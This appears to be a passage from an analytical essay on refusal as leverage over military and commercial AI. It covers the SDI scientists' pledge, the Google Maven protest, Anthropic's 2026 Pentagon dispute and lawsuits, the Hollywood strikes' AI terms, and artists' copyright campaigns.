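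The APS study appeared too late to affect any of the three budgets in the table. Congress was considering a request of $5.9 billion for 1988 when the study came out. Three days later the *New York Times* wrote that Congress expected to cut the request in half, so the study did not start the move to cut it. By June both houses were set to remove $2 billion or more. Opponents of SDI had also gained seats in the November 1986 elections. Scribner argued in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast* (1987) that studies by respected experts had made many members of Congress less willing to support the programme. The APS study probably helped those who already wanted a cut to defend it, but there is no good evidence that it changed the amount.

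The dates suggest that Congress would have cut SDI without either the pledge or the study, mainly because of its cost and slow progress. Scientists' criticism may have made the later cuts deeper. The timing fits for the pledge and the survey in 1986 and for the study in 1987, but budget records are not enough to separate their effects from those of everything else that happened in those years.

Congress also adopted one clear safeguard, for which neither group of scientists was mainly responsible. In February 1985 Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser in the Reagan administration, said that the United States should deploy a defence only if it could survive an attack and would cost less to expand than the Soviet Union would have to spend to overcome the expansion. Congress wrote both tests into the defence law for fiscal 1986, requiring the president to certify that a system met them before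 deploying it. Weinberger and the head of SDI later tried to replace the cost test with a vaguer standard of "affordability". The episode shows how much an insider could achieve by stating conditions that others could check, although Nitze was not a critic who had joined SDI to restrain it. Outside scientists had made similar points about cost and vulnerability, which may have made Congress more receptive.

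The United States had spent more than $30 billion on SDI by 1993, according to *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. That year, two years after the Soviet Union broke up, the defence secretary announced "the end of the Star Wars era" and gave priority to defences against shorter-range missiles.

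## Technology workers and companies that refused military uses of AI

The Google employees who objected to a military contract in 2018 worked for the contractor, unlike most signatories of the SDI pledge. Thousands protested, a few refused a particular task, and some resigned. In 2026 Anthropic, as a company, refused contract terms the Pentagon demanded.

### The Maven contract

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to automatically find vehicles, people and other objects in drone video, because its analysts could not watch all the footage. Google supplied some of the software. Most of its employees learned of the contract in March 2018, when the technology site Gizmodo reported it. Google said that the software only flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses. Many employees feared that the military would use it to choose targets.

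In April about 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against Project Maven, according to Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). They asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and adopt a public policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". Anyone could have checked whether Google met these demands. By mid-May about a dozen employees had resigned over Maven, Gizmodo reported. Google's parent company employed about 85,000 people, so the resignations alone could hardly have slowed its work.

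A smaller group had more direct leverage. Bloomberg reported in June that nine engineers had refused to build an air gap, a security feature that would keep a customer's data physically separate from everyone else's. Google needed the feature to compete for sensitive government work, and a senior executive postponed it after hearing the engineers' objections. This fits the prediction that refusers have more influence when they are hard to replace.

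On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told employees that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it ended in 2019. According to Gizmodo, Greene said the backlash had been terrible for the company. Her statement is good evidence that the protest caused the decision, because she had defended the contract. Most of the protesters were still employees, using what Hirschman called voice. The resignations made their complaints harder to ignore by showing that some people were willing to leave.

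Belfield attributes this kind of success partly to the scarcity of AI specialists, who could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year with little or no industry experience. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, had advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet" because there were too few of them to meet demand. Google also gave up little immediate income. Greene valued the contract at $9 million, although leaked emails suggested that the company had hoped such work would eventually bring in up to $250 million a year.

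### What the Maven protest changed

The protest did not stop the project. Google could not easily replace the workers who protested, but the Pentagon had little trouble finding other suppliers. Google kept working on the project until the contract ran out, and an executive told staff in 2019 that another contractor would take over and use Google's ordinary cloud services for some of the work. The data-analysis company Palantir became the main supplier and in 2024 won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help officers identify targets. There is no public evidence that Google's departure caused a long delay.

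The protest had more effect on the company's rules. On 7 June 2018 Google published its AI Principles and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". This was less than the employees had asked for, because Pichai said Google would still work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. In October Google stopped bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, and said it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so the principles may not have been the deciding factor.

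Google returned to large military contracts in 2022, when it was one of four companies to win a share of JEDI's replacement. In February 2025 it deleted the promise about weapons and surveillance. Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but does not rule out weapons. The old rule had lasted for more than six years, but Google had written it and could delete it without anyone else's consent.

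Belfield judged in 2020 that activists had paused the relationship between the US military and technology companies, and had "perhaps lastingly complicated" it. There is now little sign of lasting reluctance among suppliers. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer. Their main complaints included its contract law and slow purchasing. Firms that dislike military work may have been less willing to answer, but the Pentagon evidently had plenty of potential suppliers. In 2026 Google itself agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified work for "any lawful government purpose", according to a report cited in Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*.

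Researchers outside a project can also refuse to cooperate. In April 2018, fifty researchers said they would boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that its joint centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems would develop autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without human control. KAIST soon said that it would not work on such weapons. The threat was serious because a university needs foreign collaborators, but if KAIST had never planned to build these weapons, the researchers gained a public assurance without changing its plans.

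Google employees also opposed Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that the company had kept secret until reporters revealed it in August 2018. Google told a Senate committee in July 2019 that it had ended the project. Human rights groups and politicians had also criticized Dragonfly, so it is hard to say how much the employees contributed to its end. Belfield quotes an email in which two of the employees complained that fighting one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

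### Contracts that prevent withdrawal

In 2021 the Israeli government chose Google and Amazon for Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract for cloud computing and AI services. Employees at both companies protested, but managers were much less free to concede than they had been with Maven. According to Israeli press reports, a lawyer for Israel's finance ministry said the terms would prevent the companies from shutting down services in response to a boycott. In October 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported, citing leaked documents, that the companies could not cut off a government user even for breaking the companies' normal rules of use. Google has said Nimbus is not aimed at sensitive military work. It dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins at its offices in April 2024, according to the organisers.

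The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. In September 2025, after protests by its employees, Microsoft stopped providing some services to the unit. If the reports about Nimbus are right, Google and Amazon could not have done the same without breaking their contract.

Terms like these make the timing of a refusal important. Employees who object before a company signs may still prevent the deal, but those who learn of it later, as most of Google's did with Maven, would be asking the company to break a contract. Firms have also adapted to refusals by loosening their rules, firing employees who protested and selling through intermediaries such as Palantir. The Pentagon adapted by demanding broader rights from its suppliers. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to include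 "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

### Anthropic's two limits

Hegseth's order affected an existing supplier, Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its AI model, Claude, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

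Anthropic refused particular uses of its AI but was willing to continue most of its military work if the government accepted two limits. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing laws did not address.

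According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the limits would have restricted the military little in practice, and the dispute was mainly about who should set them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that officers telephone the company in real time to request an exception. An officer in the middle of an operation could reasonably object to that. On behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that a critical supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

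### From ultimatum to blacklist

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had also offered to help the military move to another supplier.

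The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to transition. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next day, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

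The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and they reached opposite conclusions.

| Law | Court | Interim decision | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252, on military purchases for national security systems | Federal district court in northern California | Blocked the designation, 26 March | Unlawful, 27 August |
| Section 4713, from a 2018 law on supply-chain security | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC | Left the designation in force, 8 April | Lawful, by 2–1, 25 September |

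Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. Congress wrote section 3252 to protect military systems from sabotage by an adversary, but Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down Claude once the military had installed it. The company had kept the same two limits for two years while receiving a top secret clearance and steady praise, and officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public. Lin also thought Hegseth's threat to treat Anthropic as essential to national security was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

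The ruling protected Anthropic from punishment, but the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Anthropic said afterwards that it still wanted to work "productively with the government", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The appeals court was more willing to accept the government's judgement about national security. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin answered this argument by saying that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. But in September Katsas and Rao held, over Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent, that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", as quoted in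 the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The September ruling concerned a different law and did not overturn the California ruling, but it allowed the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the request, because the full court had reversed decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

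The courts also disagreed about what caused the designation. In April the appeals judges wrote that Anthropic's refusal prompted it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Lin concluded that publicity was the main reason, and that the government might have quietly made a deal once it had punished the company. If Lin was right, Anthropic could have refused in private with much milder consequences, but other companies and the public would have learned little about the refusal. Lin had better evidence on this point, because the record in California included months of emails between Michael and Amodei.

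### Who took the work

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, the same day as the blacklisting. OpenAI (2026) said its three red lines ruled out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It claimed the agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's and said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

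OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use the company's system for "all lawful purposes", according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*. OpenAI relies largely on technical limits. It runs the models only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and uses its own software to check for forbidden uses. This could make its limits easier to enforce than Anthropic's, which depended entirely on the military keeping its word. OpenAI also said that the contract refers to the laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The blogger drew337494 quotes this assurance in *Perfectly Transparent* but is unsure how far to trust it.

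Outsiders cannot check most of this. The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect any proof, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's account of its protection against domestic surveillance "misleading at best". A promise to obey current law would also not answer Amodei's objection that current law permits too much.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from seven companies on its classified networks, and added an eighth within hours, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The eight were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle, the start-up Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. The Pentagon said it would use their products for "lawful operational use", DW reported. Two months later, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter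 to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the guardrails in the contracts.

By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work from Claude to other models, Michael told reporters. This included the Maven Smart System, the successor to the project that Google had left. Palantir had been using Claude in it, and military users were now trying OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said they liked ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He had led the dispute with Anthropic, so his comment is weak evidence that ChatGPT was better. But the military found substitutes within about six months and could keep using Claude while it switched, which suggests that Anthropic's refusal caused little disruption.

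Michael also regretted that the Pentagon had relied on a single model and said it now wanted several. Having several suppliers will make the next refusal less effective, because the Pentagon can lose one without much delay.

### A public standard, or a gift to less careful rivals

The main evidence that Anthropic set a public standard is OpenAI's reaction. OpenAI published red lines that covered both of Anthropic's, and it claimed to have stronger protections, although it could have accepted the Pentagon's terms without comment. It probably felt some pressure to match its rival, but it may already have planned to ask for similar limits. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did technology trade associations. The refusal also gave senators a specific question to ask about other companies' contracts.

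This is good evidence of influence on the public agenda, but much weaker evidence that anyone adopted a safeguard. OpenAI set limits but also permitted use for all lawful purposes, and Google reportedly accepted similarly broad terms. A standard that companies announce publicly but leave out of binding contracts may not restrain the military.

The refusal can also be read the opposite way, as handing the work to less restrictive suppliers. Anthropic did lose the work, leaving the Pentagon without a supplier that had insisted on two explicit prohibitions. A similar selection effect occurs when the most cautious experts leave a laboratory. But Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" terms for all AI contracts seven weeks before Anthropic's final refusal. If Anthropic had given in, the military would have had Claude without the limits too.

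The refusal weakened safeguards only if Anthropic could have stayed and kept its limits. Michael's email of 4 March makes this seem possible, since the two sides were still exchanging drafts and he thought they were close to a deal. But Hegseth had publicly called his decision final, and the drafts might have left the limits too vague to matter. Even a successful deal would have preserved a promise that Anthropic could not enforce, so the public probably lost less oversight from its departure than the word "safeguard" implies.

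The punishment may matter more than the lost contract. Anthropic told the court the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the dispute. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. A company considering a similar refusal now has to consider that it could lose many customers instead of one, which may deter other suppliers from setting limits even if they share Anthropic's concerns. A victory for Anthropic before the full appeals court would reduce that risk.

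Anthropic kept some bargaining power because it had a product the government wanted. In April 2026 it announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity work, and Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible collaboration. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to use the model, less than two months after Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Officials were willing to make an exception for a model they could not easily replace, but there is no sign that they accepted either of Anthropic's two limits in return.

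## Artists who refuse generative tools, and artists who bargain over them

The Google engineers who refused to build an air gap, and Anthropic when it rejected the Pentagon's terms, withheld something they had not yet provided. Many artists could not withhold their work, because developers had already copied it from the internet when the dispute over generative AI began. These artists could still decide which tools to use, whom to work for and whom to sue.

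The decisions people often describe as refusing AI put pressure on different groups. An illustrator who won't use an image generator costs its maker a little money and may influence clients and colleagues. A screenwriters' strike stops a studio from making films, which can change how the studio uses AI but has little effect on the companies that build it. An author who withholds books from training deprives developers of material, provided the author finds out in time and can enforce the decision. A lawsuit can make a developer pay or change where it gets its data, and a licence can set conditions on what a product does. Artists who sue or license are often willing to let training continue on better terms.

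### The Hollywood strikes of 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for American screenwriters, went on strike for 148 days from 2 May 2023. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, joined it in July and suspended its own strike in November. Both unions were negotiating with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios. Pay, especially from streaming, was at least as important an issue as AI.

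The writers wanted the studios to agree that AI could not write or rewrite scripts, that its output could not count as source material, and that nobody could train it on the writers' scripts. The source material rule affects pay and credit, because a writer can earn less for adapting existing material than for writing an original script. According to the union, the studios rejected the whole proposal and offered annual meetings to discuss new technology.

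After five months on strike, the writers won most of what they had asked for, except on AI training. Under the 2023 contract, a studio cannot use AI output to reduce a writer's credit or pay. It must tell writers if material it gives them came from AI, and it cannot require them to use AI, though they may choose to if the studio agrees. The union only reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law already forbade training AI on writers' work.

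The actors' contract requires studios to get a performer's consent before making or using a digital replica, a computer-generated copy of that person's voice or likeness, and usually to pay for its use. Its protections are weaker for synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that do not copy any particular person. A studio that wants to use one must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. Justine Bateman, an actor who had advised the union on AI, objected to the contract allowing synthetic performers at all. Members approved the contract by 78 per cent to 22, on a turnout of 38 per cent, according to SAG-AFTRA (2023).

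A strike is both a refusal and a way of negotiating. Strikers stop work but expect to return, say what would bring them back, and keep talking to the employer through their union. In Hirschman's terms, they use a temporary exit to strengthen their voice. They also leave and return together, which avoids the selection effect of individual resignations. American law helps strikers by requiring employers to bargain with a recognised union, but an AI company has no such duty to a freelance illustrator with a grievance.

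The studios moved from offering annual meetings to accepting binding rules, which is good evidence that the writers' strike worked. It is harder to judge how much the studios would have given up by granting AI protections alone, because the writers were also striking over pay and staffing. In 2023 AI could not write a usable film script, so the studios may have given up little. They also had their own reason to keep human writers, because the US Copyright Office had said it would not register material generated entirely by AI.

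### What the 2026 contracts added

Neither union went on strike in 2026. The writers reached a deal after less than a month of talks, according to KPBS's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026), and the actors followed in May.

| Subject | 2023 contracts | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on scripts | Union reserved its right to object | Studios must notify the union if they license scripts to train commercial generative AI, and the union can ask to discuss payment |
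| Synthetic performers | Notice and a chance to bargain | Studios must show "significant additional value", and the union can seek damages from an arbitrator |
| Digital replicas | Consent, and usually payment | Studios need a business reason to scan someone, and cannot use a performer's replica to replace them during a strike |

The writers' new rule on training is modest. Studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so they can license them without asking the writer. The WGA can now find out about such a licence and ask for a share of the money, but it can't block the deal. The union had other priorities. Its health fund was in trouble, and the union won changes that it expected to bring the fund at least $321 million more over four years.

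The actors had expected to propose that a studio using a synthetic performer pay into a fund whatever it would have paid a human for the role. This was known as the "Tilly Tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, studio sources called it a non-starter because the studios were not yet using synthetic performers. The union settled for a looser test. A studio that wants a synthetic performer in a role a member could play must show that it adds significant value, a term the contract doesn't define, even compared with a digital replica of a member. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, and thinks the delay and the risk of damages will deter producers.

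The test favours replicas over synthetic performers, and an actor must consent to a replica and usually gets paid for it. The union has accepted one use of AI while making another more expensive. Its 2025 commercials contract had already taken a similar approach. According to SAG-AFTRA, that contract requires consent before anyone trains AI on a performer's data, and one and a half times the usual session fee when a replica performs.

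TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports a ban on replicas during a strike. The ban protects the actors' ability to refuse work in future. A strike works because the studios can't easily replace the strikers, and a studio with good replicas of its cast could otherwise keep filming without them.

In return, the actors gave up the right to strike over AI until 2030, according to RedShark News' *No more strikes?* (2026). That is a long time to go without their strongest means of pressure while the technology is changing so fast. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reported that 91 per cent of those who voted approved the contract, but turnout had fallen to 19 per cent. About 18 per cent of eligible members therefore voted for it, compared with 30 per cent in 2023. The high approval rate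 does not show that most actors were satisfied with the AI terms.

### The authors' case against Anthropic

In August 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic for copying their books without permission to train the models behind Claude. The company had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

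The result depended on fair use, a rule in American law that allows some copying without the owner's consent. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that training was a fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative" and nobody had alleged that Claude gave users copies of the authors' books. He ruled that scanning the printed books was also fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not, and he ordered a trial over the pirated library.

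The authors argued that unlicensed training would deprive them of a market in which AI companies would pay for permission. Alsup assumed that such a market could develop but held that copyright law does not entitle authors to it. On this view, an author can refuse to license a book but cannot stop a company from buying a copy and training on it.

Anthropic had already shown that a developer could easily do without publishers' consent. In spring 2024 Tom Turvey, whom it had hired to obtain "all the books in the world", wrote to major publishers about licences. He let the conversations lapse and bought printed copies from distributors and retailers instead. Alsup also noted that training needs so much text that using any one book was about as reasonable as using another. Withholding almost any single author's book would therefore have made little difference to Claude.

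The piracy claim gave the authors much more power. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 a work for wilful infringement, and Anthropic faced a class action covering hundreds of thousands of books. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the largest copyright recovery in American history. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). By April 2026 rights holders had claimed 91.3 per cent of the works, and only 350 had validly opted out on time.

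Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to withdraw or retrain any model, or ask permission in future. The authors gave up their claims over past copying for training but kept any claims over what Claude produces and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. The settlement ended the case without setting a precedent, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* reported.

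Other judges can still disagree with Alsup about training. Two days after his ruling, Vince Chhabria, a judge on the same court, decided a similar case in Meta's favour but wrote that unlicensed training would be illegal in many circumstances, because AI-generated books could flood the market. Litigation has continued, and *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) reports eight new AI copyright suits in one month.

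The settlement gives developers a strong reason to obtain books lawfully but much less reason to obtain authors' consent. If a used book costs $10, Anthropic could have bought a copy of every work on the list for about $5 million, a three-hundredth of what it paid. Scanning would have added to the cost, but the total would still have been far less than the settlement.

The authors succeeded mostly because they had a law they could enforce. None of them had given Anthropic permission, but the settlement covered only books whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office in time. Eligibility did not depend on whether an author boycotted AI or used Claude every day. Some writers received nothing because their publishers had failed to register their books, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Publishers that still held the rights to a book generally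 took half the payment.

Refusal played a smaller part in the case against Anthropic. The three authors who brought it had to be willing to sue, and about 100 authors and publishers who rejected the settlement have sued separately, which could bring them more money or a ruling on training. But they still depend on the courts to make their refusal cost Anthropic anything.

### From petitions to licences

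In October 2024 the composer Ed Newton-Rex published a one-sentence statement calling the unlicensed use of creative works to train AI a "major, unjust threat" to the people who made them. He had resigned from Stability AI a year earlier because it defended such training as fair use. More than 10,000 people signed the statement at its launch, including the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro and the musician Thom Yorke. In February 2025 over 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios to protest a British proposal to let AI companies train on their work without permission.

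In January 2026, hundreds of American artists, including Cyndi Lauper and the band REM, signed a declaration called "Stealing Isn't Innovation", part of a campaign that the American record industry had started. Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026) reported that the declaration praised the AI companies that had signed licensing deals and called on the rest to do the same.

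These artists were refusing to supply their work for free, and most were asking for payment and the right to say no. Companies can meet that demand more easily than a call to abandon generative AI. Artists can check whether a company has signed a licence, though they often can't see its terms.

Some deals let individuals decide. In late 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book to let an AI company train on selected titles for three years, and included only authors who agreed. Declining would not stop another developer from buying the book.

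Music companies have obtained changes to the products. Universal Music settled its lawsuit against Udio, which makes a song generator, in October 2025. Udio stopped letting users download the songs they made and promised a new service trained on licensed music. A month later Warner Music settled with Udio's rival Suno, which promised to replace its models with licensed ones and to restrict downloads. Both changes followed lawsuits and came with licences, and boycotts by listeners or musicians played little part in them. They show what rights holders can get by combining a legal threat with an offer to take part.

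The record companies made these deals, and their interests differ from those of singers and songwriters. A musician who objects to AI may therefore find that a label has already agreed to a deal. Musicians' groups have complained that the companies will not disclose the terms they agreed with Udio, Suno and others, according to Complete Music Update.

### Copyright exceptions in Britain and Australia

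Governments can take away an artist's legal power to refuse by creating a copyright exception, which allows copying without permission. In December 2024 the British government proposed one for AI training that would let copyright owners opt out. The government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* lists the three alternatives it put to the public: leaving the law unchanged, requiring licences in all cases, or allowing training with no opt-out.

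Artists objected to the British government's plan for a copyright exception for AI training, arguing that they could not realistically find and opt out of every use of their work. They also lobbied Parliament, where members of the House of Lords, led by the film-maker Beeban Kidron, repeatedly voted to make AI companies disclose what they had copied. The government defeated those amendments but had to promise a report. In March 2026 it dropped the plan, and Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said "We have listened", as Screen Daily reported. The government cited "the strong views from the consultation", gaps in the evidence and changes in the industry and abroad, according to the Museums Association's *Government drops plans to introduce copyright exception for AI training* (2026). The 11,520 consultation responses had come mainly from rights holders and the creative industries.

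The ministers' claim to have listened is more believable than most such claims because they also abandoned a policy they had publicly preferred. The artists achieved this change by engaging with the government. They answered a consultation, lobbied the House of Lords and recorded an album, none of which required them to stop using AI.

Their victory preserved an existing safeguard without adding a new one. Companies still need a licence to copy protected works for commercial training in Britain, according to Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026), but they can avoid the rule by training elsewhere. The picture agency Getty Images claimed that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training on its photographs, but dropped the claim because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It lost most of the rest of its case in 2025. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s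 appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty has since appealed. By October 2026 the government had not said what it would do instead of the exception. In the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), a parliamentary committee's chair was still asking which minister was responsible.

Australian artists won an even clearer victory but may soon lose it. Their "Stop AI Theft" campaign demanded payment and disclosure, and in October 2025 the government ruled out a copyright exception for AI training, according to Global Voices (2026). The following July, AI companies offered to pay into a fund for creative workers. *AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted permission to train in Australia before it listed its shares. A week later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised artists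 control over the use and price of their work and said that "anything less" was theft, as the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) reminded him in a letter.

A leak in September revealed that ministers were considering ways to let companies train AI on Australian work, as Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) reported. One option would protect companies from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or made a set number of deals with rights holders, according to the publishers' group News/Media Alliance (2026). Artists' groups from several countries protested. In early December, more than 400 people in cartooning and comics signed an open letter in four days, according to The Point's *'Disbelief and anger'* (2026).

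A fund would pay some artists but remove their power to refuse. This would hurt even artists who want to license their work, because a company that can train without permission has less reason to offer a good price. Australia also shows that a political promise can be fragile when companies with money to invest keep lobbying. Artists there had won the public argument in July, but within about two months they were defending the same law again.

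### "No AI" rules and changes to products

Artists have had more success with organisations that depend on them. The art-sharing site DeviantArt launched an image generator in November 2022 and at first required members to opt out if they did not want AI developers to train on their pictures. Members were furious, and within about a day the site marked all their work off limits to AI training by default. But developers could ignore the label, which is one reason some artists began using software that subtly alters images to hinder training.

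In August 2024 Procreate, a popular drawing app, promised not to add generative AI to its products. Most of its customers draw, so it had a commercial reason to side with them. OpenAI would lose little revenue if those customers left, because it sells to a much broader market.

The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association said in December 2025 that books written partly with AI could compete for its Nebula Awards if their authors disclosed it. Members protested, and within days the association apologised and barred such books. A month later San Diego Comic-Con banned AI-generated work from its art show, where people could previously display such work but not sell it. The speed of these reversals suggests that artists' objections caused them. The new rules affect what counts as acceptable work within a profession, but have no direct effect on how AI companies build their models.

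Such rules can be hard to enforce. In January 2024 Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, denied using AI in an advertisement. The artist Dave Rapoza publicly stopped working for the company, and it soon admitted that the image contained AI-generated elements. It had already told its artists not to use generative AI in finished products, but said that generative features were now appearing in standard software like Photoshop. Artists who want to avoid AI may therefore need to check every tool they use.

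AI companies have made some changes of their own. In 2023 OpenAI designed its image generator DALL-E 3 to decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, and let artists ask the company to leave their images out of future training. By then artists had been protesting for a year and had sued several of OpenAI's rivals, so the company probably had their complaints in mind, though fear of lawsuits would also explain the decision. The limit was narrow, and the image generator OpenAI released in 2025 let users imitate the style of a whole studio. Many people used it to make and post pictures resembling the films of Studio Ghibli.

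Refusal does not appear to have greatly reduced the use of these tools. In a survey of the video game industry published in January 2026 by the Game Developers Conference, 52 per cent of workers said that generative AI was bad for the industry, up from 18 per cent two years earlier, yet 36 per cent used it in their jobs. The survey covered programmers and managers as well as artists, who were among the most hostile. Visual artists have told interviewers that employers pressed them to use AI, so some workers who dislike the tools may use them because they fear that refusing would put their jobs at risk.

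### A say in the tools or a market without them

The case for taking part is that designers learn from the people who use their tools. If illustrators who care about consent and craft stay away, only enthusiasts and advertisers will be left to test the product, and it will suit them. Artists who know a tool well can also say exactly what they object to and propose something better. SAG-AFTRA's contracts support this argument, because the union could tell a replica from a synthetic performer and write different rules for each.

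Artists who get early access to a tool don't necessarily gain influence over it. In 2024 OpenAI invited several hundred artists to test Sora, its video generator, before its release. That November some of them briefly gave the public access to it in protest. They complained that the company was using them for unpaid testing and publicity, and that it had to approve anything they made with Sora before they could share it. OpenAI said that taking part was voluntary and that artists had shaped the product. The testers' complaint about publicity resembles the SDI physicists' worry that their reputations would lend a project credibility. The actors' union had more influence than the testers because the studios needed its members' labour and had signed a contract with it.

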